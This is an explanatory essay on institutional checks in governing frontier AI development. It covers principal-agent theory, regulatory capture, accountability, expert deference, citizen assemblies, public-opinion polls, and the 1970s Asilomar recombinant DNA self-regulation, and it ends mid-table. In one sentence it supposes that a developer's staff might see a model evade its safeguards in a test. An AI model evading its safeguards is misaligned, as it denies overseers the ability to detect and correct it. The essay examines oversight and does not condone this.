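# Institutional checks on experts, politicians and firms in governing advanced AI development

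## Delegation, expertise and accountability: the basic ideas

Advanced AI systems are general-purpose computer programs that can write software, carry out research tasks and operate other programs with little supervision. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones. For each new system, someone has to decide whether to start the training run, how to test the result, whether to release it, and when to shut it down if something goes wrong. Most of the people affected by these decisions leave them to others, partly by choice, through electing governments, and partly because nobody has consulted them.

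Three groups make or shape these decisions. Specialists in machine learning and its risks have the knowledge to tell whether a test measures what its designers intended and what an odd result probably means. Politicians, and the officials who work under them, hold the public mandate, which gives them a claim to impose risks on people who have not individually agreed to them. Executives control the systems. They employ the staff, own or rent the computers, and can switch a program off immediately. The groups overlap. For example, a safety researcher at a frontier developer is also an employee with a salary and a manager.

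Each group has something the others lack, so the public has good reason to defer, meaning to accept another party's judgement in place of its own on some stated kind of question. Few voters could interpret the safety tests of a new model, and a public that insisted on doing so would decide badly. But this leaves open how far the public should defer and what should happen when the trusted party makes a mistake or acts in its own interest. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reforming AI companies, describes the present arrangement. Companies build the systems and make decisions about them, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Different parties therefore hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and the paper finds no structure that connects them.

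### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a general account of what can go wrong when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would have wanted.

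The principal may not know what the agent knows, which is called hidden information, or what the agent does, which is called hidden action. For example, a developer's staff may have seen a model evade its safeguards in a test that nobody outside has heard of. They may also have rushed the tests or stopped looking once the results were good enough. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. If the law requires a company to disclose every danger it finds, its managers can withhold less information, but they also have a new reason not to search thoroughly.

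Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of the agency problem into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes setting budgets and operating rules as well as observing the agent. The agent spends money on bonding, which guarantees good conduct or promises compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. In AI, a government's spending on a laboratory that tests models is a monitoring cost, and a developer's spending on an outside review of its own safety claims is a bonding cost. Since nobody can remove the divergence for free, some residual loss will nearly always remain, and a further check is worth adding only if it would save more than it costs.

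Their theory also suggests why managers sometimes hire auditors when no law requires it. Investors who can verify the accounts will supply capital on better terms, so the managers gain from the audit. This argument applies only partly to AI. Investors can refuse to buy shares, but a person whom a released model might harm usually has no contract with the developer and nothing to withhold, so the developer has less reason to reassure that person.

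Jensen and Meckling also warn against treating a firm as an individual with intentions. A firm is a legal fiction through which many people contract with each other, and agency problems arise at every level inside it. When "the company" conceals a risk, the person who concealed it may be a manager who is soon due a bonus, and the board may know as little as the public does.

Most agents in AI also serve several principals at once. The chief executive of a developer has obligations to shareholders, customers and employees, and legal duties to more than one government. These principals want different things, and each may lobby the agent for its own advantage or leave the work of monitoring to the others. An agent under conflicting instructions can also play one principal off against another. Public agencies are often in this position, because the legislature and the executive press them in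 opposite directions. Elections simplify matters somewhat by having one representative supervise on behalf of many people, but that representative is another agent who has to be monitored.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company is deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn the company 100 and benefit other people by 50. With probability *p*, it would also cause harm of 1,000. The company would bear 100 of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining 900.

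The expected value of the release to society as a whole is 150 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 15%. The expected value to the company is 100 − 100*p*, which is positive at any *p* below 100%. If *p* is 30%, the release costs society 150 on average and earns the company 70. Only the company's staff have seen the tests, so only they can know that *p* is 30%.

An obvious response is to make the company bear more of the harm, but the right share is less obvious.

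| Who decides | Gain counted | Harm counted | Releases when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Company bearing a tenth of the harm | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Company bearing two-thirds of the harm | 100 | 667 | 15% |
| Company bearing all of the harm | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Full liability makes the company too cautious here, because it would pay for all the damage while other people received a third of the benefits. If it were liable for two-thirds of the damage, its interests would match society's. No legislator could calculate that share for a real model, and a large enough harm would bankrupt the company long before it had paid what it owed.

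Suppose that concealing the risk is worth 100 to the company and that outsiders detect concealment one time in five. A penalty of *F* then costs the company *F*/5 on average, so *F* must exceed 500 to deter concealment. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If inspectors could catch half of all concealment, a penalty above 200 would be enough. If the company could never pay more than 300, no fine would deter it unless inspectors caught more than a third. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker detection only until they reach the most the offender can pay. Beyond that, only better detection helps. The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker, a fiction that Jensen and Meckling warned about, but a fine of 500 may fall on shareholders years after the manager responsible has left.

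### Rewards for what the principal can measure

Penalties and bonuses also shift an agent's attention between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

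In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom built, an agent divides effort *t* among several tasks. The effort costs the agent *C*(*t*) and brings the principal a benefit *B*(*t*), which the principal may be unable to observe. What the principal does see is a set of signals, *x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with covariance matrix *Σ*. The wage is *α*ᵀ*x* + *β*, a fixed salary *β* plus a bonus at rate *α* on each signal. The best contract maximises

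*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*rα*ᵀ*Σα*,

on the condition that the agent chooses whatever effort suits the agent best under that wage. The number *r* stands for the agent's dislike of risk, so the last term is the cost of making somebody's pay depend on noise.

Suppose an agent divides effort between speed and safety, and finds an hour of either equally burdensome. If the principal can measure speed but has no signal of safety, any bonus for speed, however small, gives the agent a reason to put all their effort into speed. Under a fixed salary the agent has no such reason to neglect safety. If the agent will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, the fixed salary can be the better contract, even though speed is easy to measure and the agent responds strongly to money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the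 tasks that compete with it.

Frontier developers are close to this case. Revenue, release dates and scores on capability tests are easy to measure, but accidents prevented by careful work are not. Besides flat pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another. At a developer, the people who judge whether a model is safe would then not share in the bonus for shipping it on time. This remedy has limits too, because managers will concentrate on the tests listed in law if only failures on those are penalised.

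### Questions of fact and questions of value

The worked example took *p* as given and set the harm at 1,000. The first number is a matter of fact, though it is hard to determine. The harm figure is partly a matter of value, since somebody has to decide how much a death or a lost livelihood counts, and whether benefits to some people can offset harm to others. Specialists have a claim to deference on *p*, but their training gives them no special authority over the harm figure.

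In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) thought the usual division of labour, in which scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends, too simple. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but science cannot answer. One example is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, if the effect is proportional to the dose. Confirming that directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another is the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of components to get an estimate of around one in ten million per reactor per year, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. To check the estimate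 by experience, they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

The chance that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe has much in common with the reactor case. The event is rare or has never happened, nobody has a complete list of the ways it might happen, and the next model differs from the last, so experience accumulates slowly. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, accepted Weinberg's term but called for him to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI because better methods for inspecting models may turn some present guesses about their behaviour into measurements, but no method will settle whether a 5% chance of some disaster is worth taking.

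Weinberg assigned different kinds of questions to different institutions. He thought scientists should settle scientific questions through debate and peer review, and politics should settle choices of value. For trans-scientific questions, he favoured adversary procedures once science had answered everything it could. In these hearings, opposing experts are cross-examined before a board with the power to decide. He reported an objection from the lawyer Harold Green that representatives of the public usually come to such hearings knowing less than the applicant does. Weinberg replied that the regulator's own staff had already examined each reactor closely, which assumes that the regulator has such staff.

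Trans-science also makes it harder to deter experts from dishonest reports. Suppose an honest report that *p* is 30% would cost a consultant future work worth 20 from the developer, and that one dishonest report in ten is exposed. The loss of reputation from exposure must then exceed 200 to keep the consultant honest. But if the consultant puts the chance of disaster at 1% and no disaster follows, nobody learns much about whether 1% was right, so the chance of exposure may be far below one in ten. In that case, the threat of punishment does little. Paying the expert from another source works better because it removes the loss of 20, an idea that economists have since tested in experiments with auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision not to depend on whether it goes ahead.

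Researchers may depend on a developer for money and also for access to its models, which the developer can grant or refuse. A researcher who loses access may be unable to do the work at all. Professional reputation can also bias judgement in either direction, since a specialist known for alarming forecasts may find a reassuring result as awkward as a company consultant finds a worrying one.

### Politicians and regulatory capture

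If questions of value belong to politics, the politician's incentives matter as much as the company's. Suppose a minister can permit or block the release in the worked example. The minister gets credit for the full benefit of 150 but takes the blame for the harm only if it arrives before the next election. If we assume a one-in-five chance that any harm would arrive that soon, the expected blame is 200*p*, and the minister gains by permitting any release with *p* below 75%. A minister can also be too cautious. After a public scare, one who expects the whole blame for an accident but credit for only 50 of the benefit will block every release with *p* above 5%, including those between 5% and 15% that were worth permitting.

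The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) explained why the first error might be common. Voters decide rarely and on many issues at once, so they have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a little. An industry that gains a great deal from the same policy will study it closely and can offer a party the votes and resources it needs. Stigler supposed that representatives would vote against harmful policies if they could count on re-election afterwards, but that industries that lost favours as a result would work to elect someone more obliging. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. On his account, industries most want control over the entry of rivals, because newcomers would take a share of any cash subsidy. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed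 a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Later writers call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in the article, and they think he claimed too much. Companies often fight regulation and lose, as many did over environmental rules, and within a decade or so of his article the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking. Stigler also treated legislators and agency officials as one group, although they face different pressures, and assumed that both acted only out of self-interest.

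Stigler found that in the early 1930s, states with longer average rail hauls, where trucks competed less with railways, allowed heavier trucks. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that these states may have had fewer people per square mile, which would make rail hauls longer and heavy trucks less dangerous.

That objection matters for AI. A licence for training large models would raise costs for newcomers, which established developers might welcome, but it might also reduce the danger. Industry support is therefore weak evidence of capture until someone shows that the rule leaves the public worse off. Capture can also happen without any payment. A regulator of a highly technical industry has to hire people who understand it. Most of them have worked in the industry and may bring its view of what counts as a problem.

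### Accountability

People use the word accountability for almost anything good in government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) tries to correct this by defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body that hears the account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not be the actor's principal. For example, a court can call a minister to account although the minister does not work for the court.

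Transparency falls short of this standard. A developer that publishes a long report on the risks of its new model gives the public information that a forum could put to good use, but publishing the report does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation also falls short, because it gathers opinions before a decision without requiring anyone to justify the decision afterwards.

Bovens counts fines, vetoes and even a ruined public reputation as consequences, and accepts that a body other than the one hearing the account may impose them. Ombudsmen and audit offices in many countries, for example, can expose bad management but not correct it, and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. He also accepts obligations that an organisation takes on voluntarily. By his test, an outside evaluator with no power over a developer can still be part of a working system of accountability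 if the developer has to answer its questions and a legislature, court or customer will act on what it finds. If nobody will act, the developer is at most answerable, not accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same distinction inside the company, where a written record of who approved a release does not create accountability unless it can lead to correction or sanction.

The two works differ on timing. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, although the prospect of having to explain themselves can make people careful in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on irreversible harm, so they demand control, meaning that someone must be able to detect the problem, challenge the decision and halt the system while this can still change the outcome. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, and the right to warn or publish does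 not confer it. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim. Proposals differ widely over who should hold stop authority.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which the people they trust may lack. She argues that people should trust only those who deserve it, and only in the matters where they deserve it, so increasing trust in general is the wrong aim. Trustworthiness depends on competence, honesty and reliability, and a person may have one without the others. A developer's engineers might be very good at making a model useful but poor at judging its dangers, or they might judge the dangers well but keep quiet about them.

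The calculations above assumed agents who conceal a risk whenever they gain by it. Some people would not conceal it whatever they stood to gain, but both kinds give an outsider the same assurances. A dishonest company can promise to be careful as easily as an honest one. Giving an outsider the right to publish unfavourable findings is more informative, because a company that expects such findings has much more to lose by it. This is why Jensen and Meckling's bonding costs can serve as evidence about the company that chooses to incur them.

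## Who should decide: the main positions and whom the public trusts

Writers on AI policy have proposed four groups to lead in governing advanced AI: the companies that build it, elected governments, specialists whom the law protects from both, and ordinary citizens. Hardly any would exclude the other groups entirely. They disagree about who should decide first and who should be able to overrule the decision.

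### Companies

Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that companies are better equipped than states to lead while a technology is new. She granted the usual case for states, which is that only they have recognised political authority, only they can pass laws, and providing public goods is their job. But she argued that legislators write rules for a technology as it stands, which then changes. In her view, few officials understand the technology well enough to judge where it is heading, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late. Companies, she said, have experts who see results as they arrive, and they already operate across borders that limit a government's reach.

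Leung's argument depends only on companies pursuing profit, not on their being kind. A company that ignores the harm it causes invites costly regulation, so it may do better to adopt in advance what a government would otherwise impose. Such a company can also lose customers and staff, and in the worst scenarios it would lose the markets it depends on. One of her precedents came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening orders for malicious uses, and American policy followed a couple of years later.

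The first of these incentives depends on the state, because a company will adopt strict rules to head off regulation only if it expects regulation. Yet Leung complained that governments are slow and uninformed. The DNA precedent is probably an easier case too, because screening loses a company an occasional sale, while withholding a finished model could let a rival take the lead. In answer to a question, Leung accepted that some companies care about safety and ethics while others do not and "can get away with it".

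She would reply that she asked companies only to lead. She said that they were insufficient by themselves, since they cannot legislate and an outside body often has to monitor their compliance. On this reading, companies draft the rules and others check and enforce them. That position is easier to defend, but it gives companies much less than final authority.

The economist Tyler Cowen took a similar side in March 2026 for a different reason. In *A simple model of AI governance*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he trusted private companies with strong AI more than the government, whichever administration held power. He still wanted some state involvement, because he expected a government that felt shut out to "lunge" and take over the industry. He favoured permanent, limited interference that does some good for safety and gives officials both some control and the feeling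 of control. This is mainly a prediction about what governments will tolerate, which is no reason to think that companies deserve the trust. The feeling of control could also be dangerous if officials came to believe they could stop a release when they could not.

### Elected governments

In *Controlling AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) compared AI with medicines, which nobody would leave the pharmaceutical industry to regulate alone. He had just testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who also asked for regulation. Marcus thought Altman was at least partly sincere but that this didn't matter because, as he understood it, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's chief executive could race ahead whatever Altman wanted. Marcus argued that any AI system should need government approval before large-scale deployment and independent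 outside audits afterwards, and that companies should be liable for harm.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Altman. Drawing on that experience, they concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The deeper argument for elected government is consent, because a vote gives people a dangerous model might harm at least an indirect say.

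Marcus warned that the industry might capture its regulators, producing rules that entrench the largest companies and do little for anyone else. He complained that the US vice-president had met technology executives while scientists were hardly mentioned. He proposed bringing in independent scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society.

A harder objection is that governments want to use AI as well as regulate it, for purposes such as surveillance and war. Many Californians seem to share this worry. In the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 76% were uncomfortable with the government using their personal information, while 63% were uncomfortable with private technology companies using it.

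Defenders of elected government can answer that voters, courts and legislatures have some power over a government, while the public cannot dismiss a company's chief executive. Governments can also hire the expertise they lack. Leung later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But people in other countries, who may face the same risks, have no vote.

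### Specialists with protected authority

Many countries leave interest rates to a central bank whose officials the government cannot dismiss for unpopular decisions. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) why Americans did not treat other technical questions the same way. Setting interest rates takes specialised knowledge, and the pain usually comes well before the benefit, so a politician facing an election is likely to choose badly. Blinder thought much the same was true of tax policy.

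Economists also argue that a government can make a promise credible by handing the decision to someone who gains nothing by breaking that promise. For example, a government wants people to believe that it will keep inflation low. Once employers and unions have agreed wages on that belief, the government can gain by cutting interest rates and letting prices rise. People foresee this, so they do not believe the promise. A minister who has promised to block any AI model that fails a safety test would face a similar temptation if a popular domestic company's model failed while a foreign rival was close behind.

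In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a specialist federal agency for AI, with the power to keep some algorithms off the market until it had reviewed them. The agency he took as a model, the Food and Drug Administration, is part of a government department and so has less protection from politicians than a central bank.

The comparison with central banks fails in one respect, because AI safety has no measure like the inflation rate. Anyone can look up inflation and see whether the bank has hit its target, but a legislature could not easily tell whether a year without AI disasters was due to the agency's skill or to luck.

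The philosopher David Estlund objected to rule by experts on principle. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the inference that someone who knows better therefore has a right to give orders. A dietician may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but that doesn't give her authority over his diet. Estlund thought political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Any group with the right education might also share biases that nobody has yet noticed.

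Supporters of protected agencies can accept all of this. A legislature created central bankers' office, gave them a goal and can change the law, so their power to set interest rates does not rest only on their knowledge of economics. Estlund's objection therefore applies much less to experts who hold power under a statute than to those who claim it because of what they know. But non-experts still have to choose the experts and notice when they are doing badly.

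### How a layperson can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice could consider

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other,
- how many other experts agree with each side,
- what qualified people think of the two, including their credentials,
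- any interests or biases that might affect their judgement, and
- their track records.

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A novice often cannot follow the arguments, and the expert who answers every point fluently may just be the better debater. The number of experts on one side is weak evidence if most of them are repeating what one teacher told them. Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, most people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

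Suppose a developer's scientist and an outside critic, both with doctorates, disagree about whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The scientist owns shares in the developer, and the critic's funders may prefer alarming results. Their past predictions about what models could do are worth checking, as are specialists' published forecasts of AI progress. But neither the scientist nor the critic has a record of predicting catastrophes of this kind, because none has happened.

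Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that someone with an ordinary education and access to the web could judge whom to believe about global warming. Such a person should ask whether a speaker has done research in the relevant field, whether they have a conflict of interest or a history of misleading people, and whether they submit work to peer review and answer criticism. The person should then check whether the speakers who pass these tests agree.

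Anderson's method gives a clear answer on climate change, where experts agree. It gives a weaker one on the dangers of advanced AI, because qualified researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Her test for conflicts of interest also rules out many of the people who know most, because they work for developers. Outside evaluators can have conflicts too. Some have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they feel they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A layperson using these methods can reject some bad advisers but may have no way to choose among the rest.

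### How much evidence a release requires

A common compromise is for politicians to choose the ends and experts to choose the means. Weinberg thought this too simple, and decisions about releasing AI models illustrate the problem. Marcus wanted an approval process to establish that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Weighing the two involves a judgment about ends, even though it sounds like a finding that specialists could make alone.

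In the earlier worked example, a release brought benefits of 150 and might cause harm of 1,000, so it was worth permitting if the chance of harm was below 15%. Suppose now that specialists see an even chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw would certainly cause the harm. A flawed model fails one safety test in a hundred on average, and a sound model never fails. These figures too are invented. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the model has the flaw is

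0.99ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.99ⁿ).

If *H* is the figure for the harm, the regulator should permit the release once this probability falls below 150/*H*.

| Harm counted as | Acceptable chance of a flaw | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 173 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 417 |

Although the specialists agree on every fact here, the number of tests rises almost fivefold as someone gives the harm more weight. Richard Rudner made the general point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

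Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. In the example, specialists would supply the formula and a politician would supply *H*. This preserves much of the compromise, and it would be better than a regulator announcing that a model was "safe" without giving a threshold.

Value judgements also affect the figures that go into the formula. Someone has to decide what counts as a failed test and how hard testers should try to provoke a failure. Heather Douglas described a toxicology case in which pathologists counted different numbers of cancers on the same slides of rat livers. A pathologist who calls borderline slides cancerous makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will pass and more likely that a harmless one will fail. Testers who classify a model's borderline answers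 face the same choice.

Disagreements about fact also matter. A specialist who initially put the chance of a flaw at 10% would approve the model with no tests if the harm were 1,000, and would ask for 198 clean tests instead of 417 if it were 10,000. A legislature that sets *H* therefore still needs to know what probability the specialists started with and why. It also has to be willing to state *H* in public, and few politicians want to be seen putting a figure on a large number of deaths.

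### Citizens

If no profession has special authority over *H*, one option is to ask the people who would bear the harm. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed giving assemblies of citizens chosen by lot a central place in lawmaking. A random sample brings together more kinds of experience than an elected parliament, and its members need no campaign money and have no seat to defend. Unlike most voters, they also have time to question experts.

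The best-known precedent is an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, which studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing it. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

The experiments on AI have been more modest. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. Meta worked with Stanford University to consult about 1,500 people in four countries on how chatbots should behave. California has a permanent state programme for public deliberation, Engaged California. In May 2026 it opened a round on AI and jobs, its third according to *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026). In the first round, after the Los Angeles fires, residents left over 2,500 comments, cast 3,977 votes on policy options and settled on five priorities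 for rebuilding.

The round on AI began with an open invitation to every Californian, so participants selected themselves. They could also ask to join live discussions later. The governor ordered departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves the departments to judge what is practicable. The round covered work and the economy, and the invitation did not mention which models a company may train or release. In any consultation, whether run by a state or a company, citizens can answer only the questions the organisers ask.

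Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objected to giving assemblies any power. Their members change their minds as they learn, as intended, but they then no longer think as the rest of the public does. Everyone else would have to defer to a few dozen people they did not choose and cannot dismiss. This is close to Estlund's complaint about experts.

The Irish procedure answers much of it, because the assembly advised and the voters decided. An assembly on AI could recommend a value for *H*, or a way of setting it, for a legislature to adopt for some years. Its members would need to see how much testing and delay each choice would involve. An assembly that needs several weekends could not rule on every release, and a referendum on each new AI model would be absurd. None of these exercises on AI has attempted to recommend a value for *H* or a way of setting it.

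### Whom the public trusts

Pollsters can ask far more people than an assembly could hold, but respondents have no time to learn about the issues or debate them. Four of the larger polls in 2025 and 2026 asked quite different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans about their confidence in the government and in companies. Gallup asked who should write the rules and who should run the tests (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The AP-NORC Center asked about the political parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Klaus and colleagues asked Californians whether they agreed with a series of statements.

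| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026, ±1.6 points | Confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | A great deal or quite a bit 5%, some 20%, not too much or none 67% |
| Pew Research Center | Same | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | A great deal or quite a bit 8%, some 25%, not too much or none 59% |
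| Vigers and Lall | US adults, nationally representative, 2025 | Who should create rules for companies developing AI | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | Same | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026, ±2.9 points | Which party they trust to do a better job of handling AI | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |
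| Klaus and colleagues | 1,601 California adults, June and July 2025, ±3.4 points | Whether government should require safety tests of the most advanced systems and a detailed plan for preventing harm | Agree 77% |
| Klaus and colleagues | Same | Whether organisations investing in AI should help set guidelines for its safe use | Agree 72% |

Some of the differences come from how the questions were asked. Gallup's respondents could evidently give more than one answer, since the percentages add up to well over 100, and the government and companies acting together came out level. The Californians could agree with both statements, and most did. Fox News reported in December 2025 that voters, asked which single body should oversee AI, split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president.

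Companies come out slightly ahead of the government on Pew's two questions, but the questions are not directly comparable. Whether the government would regulate effectively is mostly about competence, while whether companies would behave responsibly is mostly about honesty and care. Someone who thinks companies are selfish and the government is merely incapable could answer "not too much" to both.

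Whether people trust technology companies more than the government also depends on which part of the government they have in mind. In June, Gallup (2026) asked about confidence in American institutions generally, and 27% of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, 20% in large technology companies and 9% in Congress.

Confidence in the government also changed with the party in power. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's results with those from eighteen months earlier, in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. Because the two parties moved in opposite directions, many people were probably judging the president rather than the ability of federal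 agencies.

These poll results don't show who deserves trust, in O'Neill's sense of being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Hardly any respondents have seen a developer's test results or an agency's staff list. Their low confidence in companies is reasonable given what they can observe, but it would probably be much the same if one developer were scrupulous and another reckless. Gallup's 72% for independent experts deserves more weight, because respondents didn't need to know how any particular body performs, only that a company testing its own product has an interest in the result. Such an interest is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and the easiest for a layperson to use.

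People can speak with more authority about what they want and whether anyone represents them. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 Americans, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving the development of AI (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. This is a clear preference for safety over speed, but it doesn't settle how much testing a model needs before release, because a regulator who demanded 85 clean tests and one who demanded 417 could both claim to be following it.

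## Recombinant DNA research: scientists regulating themselves in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. To copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The scientists best able to judge the risk also wanted to do the experiments, and at first they alone decided what precautions to take.

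### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson had a stake in this history, because he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975 and issued the rules that followed.

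By 1973 a new enzyme had made joining DNA much easier. Biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy gave the task to Berg. The resulting letter to scientific journals, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

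The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) mentions a company that encouraged compliance by selling the necessary enzymes on the understanding that customers would not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the work there, in effect banned the experiments.

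The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg finalised the list of about 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting was over. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, limited discussion to the safety of the experiments. The participants were not to discuss whether anyone should do this research at all, or how to keep it out of biological weapons.

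The scientists disagreed sharply even on safety, partly because each specialty feared that outsiders would restrict its work. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British participant, promoted the idea of breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for injuries and that the Department of Labor might end up writing their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

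The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The final version, published as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment.

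| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
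| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
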